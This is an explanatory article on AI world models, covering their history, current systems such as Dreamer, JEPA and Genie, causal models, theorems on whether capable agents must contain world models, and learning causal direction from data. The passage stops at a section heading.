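# World models in AI: causal structure, evidence from the brain, and safety

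## What is a world model, and why link it to causality, the brain and AI safety?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Given a picture of a cup on a table and the action "push the cup over the edge", a good world model predicts that the cup will end up on the floor. Engineers build such models so that robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs can predict what an action will do before taking it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use a similar idea to explain how people and animals plan.

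AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers in the field are interested in world models because they hope that, if a system chooses its actions by consulting a model of the world, people who can examine that model may be able to predict what the system will do. They often add that the model should be causal, meaning that it should represent which things cause which others, because a record of what usually occurs together becomes unreliable when somebody intervenes.

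### Models and policies

The core of a world model is its transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action taken, usually written p(s′ | s, a). Suppose a robot in front of a locked door can either push it or turn the key. Pushing leaves the door shut with probability 1, while turning the key opens it with probability 0.95, because the key sometimes jams. These probabilities make up the transition function for this example. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying to collect reward, "world model" often means the transition function plus a predictor of the reward, according to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

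An agent seldom sees the whole state. The robot's camera shows the door but not the bolt behind it. The agent therefore has to infer the state from its history of observations and actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the classical method. The agent first runs its previous beliefs about the state through the transition function, then reweights each possible state by how well it accounts for the new observation. If the robot turns the key and detects no movement, it should raise its estimate of the probability that the door is bolted.

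Neural networks rarely carry out this calculation explicitly. They use the observations so far to compute a latent state, a compact internal description of the situation. Zhu warns against confusing this latent state with the real state of the environment. The network constructs the latent state, and the two need not match one to one, so reading facts about the world straight out of it may be misleading.

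A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it observes, and an agent can learn one without an explicit world model. In behaviour cloning, engineers record people doing a task and train a network to give high probability to the actions those people took. The training objective does not refer to the consequences of those actions. Model-free reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error, but it also does not build a predictor of what happens next. Zhu describes some well-known weaknesses of behaviour cloning: it needs demonstrations of nearly everything, it cannot surpass the people it imitates, and its small mistakes lead it into situations those people never encountered, where it makes larger mistakes.

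A planning agent uses its world model when it decides what to do. It proposes action sequences, runs each one through the model for a fixed number of steps, and scores the predicted end point by its distance from the goal. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning after each action keeps errors in the model from accumulating.

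Planning requires computation at every step, and a plan is only as good as the model behind it. The advantage is that the model can be reused. If the door gets a new lock, the planner only has to correct a few entries in its transition function. If the goal changes to keeping the door shut, it needs no new knowledge. A cloned policy that has learned "turn the key" would need new demonstrations in both cases.

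The two kinds of agent are less distinct in practice. Some systems train a policy on experience generated by the world model, and the policy then acts without planning. Zhu points out that even a policy that was never trained to predict anything may have to capture some of the environment's dynamics implicitly to act well. Researchers have proved theorems about how much it must capture.

The term "world model" has come to cover many things. Zhu uses a deliberately broad definition, which includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, Alexandre LeBrun, who runs the world-model company AMI Labs, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". For safety, it is more useful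 to define a world model narrowly, as a model that predicts what happens next given a state and an action, because people can check its predictions.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world and test hypotheses on it before acting. In Mint's paraphrase, a creature without such a model could do little more than flinch from pain and reach for food. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990. In his design, a controller chose actions and an additional network learned to predict the next inputs from earlier inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with modern neural networks. One network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, another predicted how those numbers would change, and a small controller acted on the result. According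 to Zidan and colleagues, the idea became especially influential in modern deep learning because this work showed that an agent could learn such compressed representations and use them for control. Ha and Schmidhuber also showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that the networks generated.

### How current world models work

Latent dynamics models are the most direct successors to Ha and Schmidhuber's system, and Dreamer is the best-known series of them. An encoder turns observations into a latent state, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In the earlier Dreamer models, a decoder also had to reconstruct the image from the latent state, which forced that state to retain the image's content. The policy then learns from long sequences of predicted latent states, which are far easier to generate than real experience.

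*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced the fourth version, Dreamer 4, and its recipe has three stages:

- The developers first train the encoder and the dynamics network on video with recorded actions. The encoder learns by filling in parts of the frames that the developers hide from it. The dynamics network learns through an objective that lets it generate each step quickly and keeps errors from accumulating.
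- They then add a policy and a predictor of reward to the same network, and tune these on the task.
- Finally the policy improves by reinforcement learning, entirely on imagined experience.

The training data came from 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, with every key press and mouse movement recorded but no rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview since revised to cover the system, the resulting model was accurate enough to train policies on imagined experience alone. The trade-off was slower generation than in earlier Dreamers. Such a result is easier to achieve in Minecraft than in most hospitals or on most roads, because the game's rules never change and thousands of hours of labelled play were available.

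A latent dynamics model does not have to reconstruct images. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules, using a model that predicted only the quantities needed for planning. This is efficient, but it also means that a very capable planner's model may contain little that a person would recognise as a picture of the game.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has built a research programme around world models that do not predict images. His Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, dates from 2022. An encoder turns the present observation and a later one into representations, or "embeddings". A predictor then estimates the later representation from the earlier one, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the actual later representation. Because the network does not have to predict pixels, it can leave out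 details such as the flicker of leaves behind a car and use its capacity to predict where the car is going.

If a JEPA's encoder maps every observation to the same constant, the predictor is always right but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and a JEPA needs an extra mechanism to prevent it. LeWorldModel, a recent version that Zhu describes, pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction, so they cannot all be the same. Collapse is the extreme case of a more general problem, which is that a network may keep what is easy to predict and discard what matters for the decision.

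Meta's V-JEPA applies the method to video, with no record of actions. It learns how scenes tend to unfold but not what an agent's own movements would do, so it needs further training on data with actions before a robot can plan with it. Zidan and colleagues count its successor, V-JEPA 2, among the systems that have turned large-scale pretraining into a usable simulator for robot planning. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and now pursues the approach at AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in July, says he regards large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a dead end. Many researchers disagree, and some believe that language models already contain world models, a dispute that depends on test results.

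Interactive video generators, by contrast, predict the pixels themselves. The user presses a key, and the model generates the next frames of the scene in response. Google's *Project Genie* defines a world model in nearly the narrow sense, as a simulation of how an environment evolves and how actions affect it. Internet video has no record of which buttons anyone pressed, so the original Genie learned a set of "latent actions" from the changes between frames and generated new frames conditional on those actions. Zhu notes that mapping these learned actions to a real robot's commands is a separate challenge.

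Genie 3, from August 2025, ran at 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for "a few minutes", Google said, as quoted in The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025). Mint later gave a limit of 60 seconds for Project Genie, the public prototype that Google built on the model, perhaps because the prototype had a tighter cap. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version in October 2026, with sound, better physics and steering by Google's Gemini models. It holds a scene together for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Gemini plans steps and checks frames, so what happens next in a Genie 4 world depends partly on a language model as well as on learned physics.

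World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, tries to fix the consistency problem by modelling space explicitly. Its Marble system generates a whole 3D scene at the outset, whereas Genie generates each new room as the user enters it. The company's newer model, *Atlas* (2026), generates video that must be consistent in 3D with everything in its input.

These designs differ in how easily an outside examiner can check their predictions, which has little to do with how well they perform. A person can watch a Genie prediction and see that a ball has passed through a wall. A JEPA prediction is a list of numbers that another tool has to translate. But even a model of everything on film can still leave out the cause of an event. Mint gives the example of a broken freezer at the back of a shop, which spoils the fish while no camera is pointing at it.

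### What makes a model causal

Suppose that on any given day a storm comes with probability 0.3. A barometer's needle falls with probability 0.9 before a storm and with probability 0.1 otherwise. (In reality low air pressure drives both the storm and the needle. The example folds the pressure into the storm so as to have only two variables.)

The needle falls before a storm on 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all days and without a storm on 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of them, so it falls on 0.34 of all days. If you see it fall, the probability of a storm is therefore 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

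Now you push the needle down with your finger. The probability of a storm stays at 0.3, because moving the needle does not affect the weather. The needle is in the same position in both cases, but the right prediction differs by almost 50 percentage points. The table of how often storms and falling needles occur together does not distinguish the two cases. You also need to know that the causal influence runs only from the storm to the needle.

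A structural causal model writes this knowledge down. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that say how the variable's causes and some unobserved factors produce its value. Here there are two:

- storm = f(unobserved weather factors)
- needle = g(storm, unobserved quirks of the instrument)

Each equation has a direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. An intervention, written do(needle = down), replaces the needle's equation with "needle = down", so the needle no longer depends on its usual causes. The storm's equation is unchanged, which is why the answer is 0.3.

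Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what one can infer from seeing something, as with the 0.79. The second, intervention, covers what follows from doing something, as with the 0.3. The third and highest, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

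Answering a counterfactual question about a barometer requires knowing how it fails as well as how often. Suppose the needle fell yesterday but no storm came. Would it have fallen if there had been a storm? To answer, we use what happened to infer the unobserved factors, change only whether a storm came, and recompute the rest. Suppose the barometer is stuck low on 10 per cent of days, stuck high on another 10 per cent, and works otherwise. The needle then falls before 90 per cent of storms and on 10 per cent of other days. Yesterday's false alarm means it was stuck low, so it would also have fallen if there had been a storm. A barometer that reads backwards on 10 per cent of days and works otherwise has the same two rates. But with that barometer, the false alarm means it was reading backwards yesterday, so the needle would have stayed up in a storm.

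The two instruments therefore match on every association and every intervention but imply opposite answers to the counterfactual. If each day yields a single reading, no amount of weather records can show which one is on the wall. To find out, somebody has to open the case and look at the mechanism. The same limit applies to questions such as "would the patient have lived if the system had recommended the other drug?", which people tend to ask after an accident.

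An action is an intervention, but whether a transition function that takes actions as input is a model of the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy depends on where its data came from. Imagine a harbourmaster who pushes a barometer's needle down whenever the radio warns of a storm, as a signal to the boats. A network trained on his logbook, without access to the radio warnings, will learn that storms follow pushes and predict a storm whenever anyone pushes the needle. Although its input includes an action, it has learned only an association. A transition function also tends to treat the state as a single block, whereas a structural causal model divides the world into separate mechanisms.

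Those separate parts matter most under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it is used in. Robot builders call one form of this the "sim-to-real gap", when skills learned in a simulator fail on real floors. If the barometer's climate changes so that storms come with probability 0.6, a falling needle means a storm with probability 0.93, and a predictor that memorised 0.79 is out of date. If instead the climate stays the same but the instrument breaks, so that the needle falls on half of all days whatever the weather, a fall carries no information and the probability of a storm is back to 0.3. Someone with the causal model can handle either change by replacing one equation and keeping the other, while someone with only the correlation can see that it has changed but can't tell which part to fix. This is the main technical reason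 for thinking that causal models would work better in unfamiliar conditions, though it assumes that one knows, or can find out, which mechanism has changed.

### The Tübingen workshop

On 18 and 19 June 2024, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR held a workshop in Tübingen, Germany, called "World Models: Causality, Neuroscience, and AI Safety". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen hosted it. According to the ELLIS Institute's summary, the workshop aimed to give participants an in-depth understanding of causal world models and their implications for interactive AI systems. Participants would also explore the role of world models in neuroscience, and so how the brain processes information and adapts to new situations, and discuss the challenges of building world models for AI safety.

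The first day was mostly about causality, according to the programme in ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *CIFAR Workshop* (2024). Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute asked what makes a representation causal. Simon Lacoste-Julien of the University of Montreal presented results on identifiability, which is whether the available data and assumptions determine a model uniquely (in the case of the two barometers, they do not). Dhanya Sridhar, also of Montreal, spoke on causal modelling in the era of in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input. LeCun, Léon Bottou of Meta and Max Welling of Amsterdam also spoke, and Chris Williams of Edinburgh discussed generative models for understanding scenes. The day ended with an hour-long panel on causality.

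Neuroscience filled most of the second morning. SueYeon Chung of New York University presented a theory of how biological and artificial networks represent concepts. Thomas Parr of Oxford spoke on generative world models for active inference, a theory that brains act to make their predictions come true. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs described attempts to make cultured neurons process information in useful ways, and Aapo Hyvärinen of Helsinki asked what AI can reveal about human suffering.

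Safety had the thinnest share. No talk had the word in its title. Richard Zemel of Columbia came closest, with uncertainty and responsible deployment in language models, and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who has since become one of the best-known advocates of safer AI designs, spoke by video link before the closing panel. Causality and neuroscience arrived in Tübingen with established results to present. The connection to safety was more of a proposal, and it takes three claims to make it work:

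- Capable agents need causal models. If that is so, any sufficiently capable system contains one, whether or not its designers meant it to, and an examiner has something definite to look for. If it is not, a system might perform very well on correlations and fail without warning when conditions change.
- The brain shows how such models work. Animals cope with new situations far better than most machines have done, on little data, so a brain might offer a design worth copying. That requires evidence that brains hold causal models in the sense above, with interventions and counterfactuals, and are not simply good at prediction.
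- Such models make AI safer. This one does not follow from the other two. A burglar with an accurate plan of the building is a better burglar, and a causal world model will serve bad goals as readily as good ones. Any gain in safety has to come from what the model allows other people to do: foresee the system's behaviour, inspect what it takes to be true, or stop a plan before the system carries it out.

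## Must a capable agent have a world model, and must that model be causal?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence does not require a model of the world. He said the world is its own best model. A robot can look again whenever it needs to know something, so he thought every kind of intelligent behaviour could emerge from a loop of perceiving and acting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, concede that later work has largely supported him, because engineers have built agents that handle a wide range of tasks and environments without explicit world models. They also note growing evidence that such agents learn world models implicitly.

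Other researchers have tried to prove that competence alone guarantees a model.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is two decades older than Brooks's paper. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind vary, and the hunter's brain has to respond to each combination so that the shot still hits.

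In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves lower entropy.

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. One could then make one action slightly more frequent and the other slightly less, in whichever direction makes the outcome probabilities more uneven. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep a single action and drop the rest. The resulting regulator has exactly one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model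 of the system because its actions are the system's states passed through a mapping.

This is a very weak sense of "model". A rule that gives one action for each state is just a policy and need not predict anything. Richens and colleagues point out that the rule could even prescribe the same action in every state. A paperweight, for example, holds papers down whatever the wind does. Because the outcome never varies, the paperweight is an optimal regulator, and by this definition it is a model of the wind. The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby say that others may do equally well without being models, though these will be unnecessarily complex.

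In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2023) argues that the proof shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose its action from that. The proof does not show that the regulator actually works out the state internally. Wentworth then gives a modified theorem, with a fairly general condition under which an optimal regulator does have to build an internal model. A reader's comment on the post cites the mathematician John Baez, who also doubts that the 1970 paper proves what it sets out to prove. The comment suggests that people may have read the confident title, seen the citation count and assumed that somebody else had checked the proof. The paper now has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good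 Regulator Theorem*.

Brooks's side of the argument also persists. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They preserve the intuition behind the theorem by introducing an observer, who can interpret any agent that manages a regulation task in terms of a model. But because that interpretation is always available, an auditor can learn little from it. An auditor would want a theorem that links a specific, checkable model to a specific level of competence.

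### Agents that cope with changed environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a theorem of this kind. Their agent must keep making good decisions when the environment changes, not just keep an outcome steady.

They describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Such a network is enough to answer any question about interventions, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. It is not always enough to answer counterfactual questions, so it would not distinguish the barometer that sticks from the one that reads backwards.

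The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the difference between its average payoff and that of the best possible policy. The main assumptions are these:

- The agent has low regret under every "local" shift. A local shift changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or turning every yes into a no. Random mixtures of such shifts count too.
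- These shifts can hit any variable in the environment, including variables that the agent cannot observe.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, but gets no chance to retrain.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. A doctor who sorts patients by risk satisfies this condition, while a robot that moves furniture does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise there would be nothing to learn.

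Assuming that the agent knows about the shift strengthens the result. Adapting without being told about the shift is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

Under these assumptions, the decisions of an agent with zero regret exactly determine the causal network over all the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent has a little regret, its decisions determine an approximate network, in which some weak arrows may be missing and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on numerical coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

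The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a harbourmaster decides each day whether to send the boats out. Keeping them in earns 0, while sending them out earns 10 on a calm day and loses 10 in a storm. An examiner knows these payoffs and wants to find p, the probability of a storm after somebody pushes the barometer's needle down.

He tells the harbourmaster that somebody has either pushed the needle down, with probability q, or caused a storm, with probability 1 − q. The needle is down in both cases. The theorem requires good decisions even under interventions on the weather. If q is 1, a harbourmaster who understands barometers knows that the chance of a storm is still 0.3. Sending the boats out then earns 4 on average, so she sends them. If q is 0, a storm is certain and she keeps them in.

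The examiner tries intermediate values of q until he finds the one at which she switches. The two choices are equally good there, so q(10 − 20p) − 10(1 − q) = 0, which gives p = 1 − 1/(2q). She switches at q = 0.714, so p is 0.3. He gets 0.3 again with the needle pushed up, so moving the needle makes no difference to the weather. A harbourmaster who confused seeing the needle's position with setting it would put p at 0.79 and keep the boats in even at q = 1, for a regret of 4 a day.

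In Richens and Everitt's worked example, two hidden yes-or-no variables both affect the payoff. From four such switching points, we can work out which variable influences the other and how strongly. For longer causal chains, the proof starts at the payoff and works backwards one variable at a time.

They also tried the method on simulated data from 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a yes-or-no decision. They recovered the networks from the agents' decisions and measured how the errors varied with the amount of regret they allowed, with random guessing for comparison. This shows that the procedure works in very small worlds where the assumptions hold by construction, but it provides little evidence about whether any large trained system satisfies them.

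The main difficulty with applying the theorem is that it derives the complete causal network from an agent's ability to cope with every possible change to every variable. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. This is plausible for one treatment, but no doctor has to cope with every possible change to every variable in the body. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer shifts has still learned part of the network, but they do not prove how much. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, because the assumption that decisions don't affect it mostly serves to simplify the proofs.

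The same paper also proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal network can work out a good policy for any of these shifts and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. This may help explain how narrow training produces broad ability, since an agent that learns the network to earn one reward could use it to pursue a quite different goal.

### Agents that pursue long chains of goals

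Most agents that people worry about do affect their environment. In 2025, Richens and colleagues studied such agents, varying the goal instead of the environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The transition probabilities stay the same over time, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal specifies some target states or actions and a time for reaching them, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

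The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 achieves it at least 48 per cent of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

The theorem then says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

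For an action that succeeds half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.04, the error at depth 50 is at most √(0.5 / (49 × 0.96)), or about 0.10. At depth 500 it is at most about 0.03. Greater depth can also compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, still has an error of at most about 0.10 at depth 500.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01, the error at depth 50 can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues take this to suggest that imperfect agents only need to model the more common transitions. This is a problem for safety because the transitions that people most want a system to know about, such as a brake failing, are often rare.

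### How to extract the model

The proof contains a procedure for reading the transition function out of the policy by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose an examiner wants to know how likely a turn of the key is to open the robot's door, and the true probability is 0.95. He offers the robot two ways to succeed:

- It can raise its left arm, then turn the key 20 times, relocking the door in between, and open the door at most k times.
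- It can raise its right arm, then turn the key 20 times in the same way and open the door more than k times.

The robot cannot influence whether the key jams, so it can only pick the more likely alternative, and its first movement reveals its choice. With k = 10, it raises its right arm. The examiner then increases k one step at a time. At k = 18, "more than 18" still has a probability of 0.74. At k = 19, "at most 19" has a probability of 0.64, so the robot switches to its left arm. The examiner subtracts a half from 19, divides by 20 and gets 0.925, fairly close to 0.95. More turns of the key give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal. Each turn counts as two sub-goals and the first movement as one, so 20 turns make a goal of depth 41.

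An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. Even with a failure rate of 0.7, it has to switch between k = 18 and k = 20, because at any other point it would be choosing an alternative that is far too unlikely. The estimate would lie between 0.875 and 0.975.

The examiner repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome to obtain the whole transition function. He does not need access to the network's internals. He also does not need the robot to be good at every goal of that depth, because the proof uses only a small family of goals like these for each transition.

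Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In this version the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. A robot that knows its key, for instance, should prefer to bet on 58 clean openings in a row over a single jam, but not on 59. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of increasing depth. These are some of the average errors in the extracted probabilities:

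| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 3,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

Asking about deeper goals hardly helped with the agents that had little experience, presumably because they did not know the environment well. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The most encouraging finding is that the extraction still worked well for agents whose average regret was low.

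This result calls for caution because the agents were model-based, meaning that they planned with an explicit world model. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, but it was recovering a model that the researchers had built in. A test on agents trained without a model would bear more directly on the dispute with Brooks.

The errors are also harder to interpret than they look. Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over all combinations of state, action and outcome. The probabilities of an action's 20 possible outcomes add up to 1, so a table of zeros would have an average error of 1/20, or 0.05. If the averages do cover every combination, the models extracted from agents trained for 3,000 steps or fewer were less accurate than the table of zeros, and only those from better-trained agents were clearly more accurate.

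### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound gives no information at n = 1, and a better proof would not change that. Richens and colleagues show separately that an agent can be perfect at goals that its first action must achieve immediately, even though its behavior gives no information about any transition probability.

Such an agent only has to know which action is best. A robot whose goal is to open the door at the next step should turn the key if turning it works more often than pushing. It behaves the same way whether the key works 95 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, as long as pushing is worse. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, and the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities. The sizes of the probabilities begin to matter when the agent has to compare long sequences, because the chance of 20 successes in a row depends heavily on the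 chance of one.

So Brooks may still be right about systems that only react. If a developer makes a system safer by restricting it to immediate goals, this theorem does not imply that the system contains a world model for an auditor to find.

### New tasks need less causal knowledge than new environments

The model in the 2025 theorem is a transition function, which is causal in one respect, because it describes the effects of the agent's own actions. An agent must predict those effects accurately to be competent at long sequences of goals. For example, an agent that had learned about barometers from the harbourmaster's misleading logbook would choose badly if it had to achieve goals by pushing the needle itself.

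But a transition function may not specify what causes what within a single moment. Suppose the state on each day consists of the weather and the position of a barometer's needle. The transition function gives the probability of every combination tomorrow, given today's combination and the agent's action. An agent can use these probabilities to plan for any goal that its existing actions can reach. It does not need to know whether the storm moves the needle or the needle brings the storm, because the same probabilities are compatible with both.

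An agent does need causal knowledge once its environment changes, as when a barometer it relies on breaks. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new tasks. They suggest that abilities may form a hierarchy that matches Pearl's hierarchy of questions, with each ability provably requiring a certain amount of causal knowledge. They leave open exactly how much causal knowledge the transition function contains.

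This complicates the claim that capable agents need causal models. A system could excel at a wide variety of tasks in a stable environment without having the causal structure that would help it when conditions change. Its performance on new tasks in that environment would not reveal this gap.

### Hidden states and random choices

The 2025 theorem applies to agents that see the full state of the environment and always respond the same way to the same situation. Few real agents are like this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

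If the agent randomises its choices, the examiner gets noisier information and has to find the value of k at which the agent's first movement changes from mostly right to mostly left. The method requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices contain no information about the environment. The error bound is also looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, it is about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.04 at depth 501, compared with 0.10 and 0.03 for an agent that does not randomise.

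The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent, so the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof do not require the agent to find its way around. There is no time limit, so after its first movement the agent can wander at random and will eventually reach the right state as often as necessary. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, which is between two alternatives whose probabilities depend on the transition in question.

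The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the theorem would fail in this environment, because an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalizing slowness might also make the theorem fail. Both changes would make the setting more realistic, since people usually judge an agent by results that somebody can observe and rarely give it unlimited time. How much an agent in that setting has to know about its environment is an open question.

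Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. The original proof uses goals with a very large number of alternatives, since "at most 10 successes in 20 turns" covers every order in which those successes could occur. The simpler goals compare a run of successes with a run of failures, as in the 2025 experiment, and the error shrinks faster as depth increases. The conclusion therefore requires the agent to be competent at far fewer things.

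### Having the information and using it

The theorems show that a sufficiently competent agent's policy contains the information in a world model. They do not show that the agent has a component that predicts what happens next, or that it consults such a component when it acts. Richens and colleagues say plainly that they make no claim about how the agent uses the information or what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense.

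A lookup table could yield a good transition function without predicting anything, because the extraction procedure examines only the agent's first action. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and goals of about depth 50 require 24 questions for each combination. A table of 48,000 memorised answers would therefore be enough, but it would be useless for any question outside the list.

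A defender of the theorems can reply that no real system could store a table of answers to all possible goals, because the number of goals grows so fast with depth that the table would be impossibly large. A system that handles most of them has to compute its answers from something more compact, and a world model is the obvious candidate. This argument is probably right for very general agents, but it is about memory and efficiency and is not part of the theorems.

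The extracted model may also differ from the one the agent uses. The procedure recovers the true dynamics of the environment, to within the error bound, because it applies to agents that succeed there. If we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An auditor would usually prefer this version, since a system's mistakes about the world are often what makes it dangerous. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which Brooks denied.

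Applying either theorem to a real system also requires showing that the system is competent enough. Regret and failure rate both compare an agent with the best possible policy, which can't be worked out without knowing how the environment works. Richens and colleagues could calculate it in their test because they had generated the environment themselves. For a system that trades shares or writes software, nobody knows what the best possible policy would achieve, or therefore how accurate a model either theorem guarantees.

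## Can an AI system learn causal structure from data?

Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. The theorem does not explain how the agent could learn that structure, and records of what usually happens are not enough to learn it from.

Suppose a weather station keeps records for 1,000 days, and they match the barometer's probabilities exactly:

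| | Needle falls | Needle stays up |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 270 days | 30 days |
| No storm | 70 days | 630 days |

In the familiar model of these records, storms cause readings. Another model has readings causing storms, with the needle falling with probability 0.34 and a storm following with probability 0.79 if it fell and about 0.05 if it stayed up. Both models reproduce all four cells of the table, and another million days of records would not help us choose between them. But if somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the probability of a storm is 0.3 under the first model and 0.79 under the second.

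People dismiss the second model because they know what a barometer is. An algorithm that has only the table needs extra assumptions or a different kind of data.

### How changes reveal the direction

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out two such assumptions in 2021, and the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) restates them. The principle of independent causal mechanisms is that the process behind the data consists of separate modules. Intervening on one module does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, repairing a barometer does not change the weather, and knowing how often storms occur does not help you tell how well the barometer works. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few of these modules.

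Together, the assumptions make a change in conditions informative about causal direction. Here are the numbers each model needs in the original climate, in one with twice as many storms, and with the broken instrument, whose needle ignores the weather:

| | Original | Stormier climate | Broken instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Storms cause readings** | | | |
| Chance of a storm | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
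| Chance the needle falls, with / without a storm | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| **Readings cause storms** | | | |
| Chance the needle falls | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a storm, needle down / up | 0.79 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

Each change alters one mechanism in the correct model but both in the reversed one. Given data from all three conditions, an algorithm that selects the model with fewer changes will therefore pick the right direction without anyone touching the needle. Because changes are sparse, a causal model also needs only partial repair after a shift. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling.

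The assumptions can fail, for example if a wetter climate brings more storms and also rusts the barometers. Both mechanisms then change at once, and the comparison may no longer favour the right model.

### From pixels to variables

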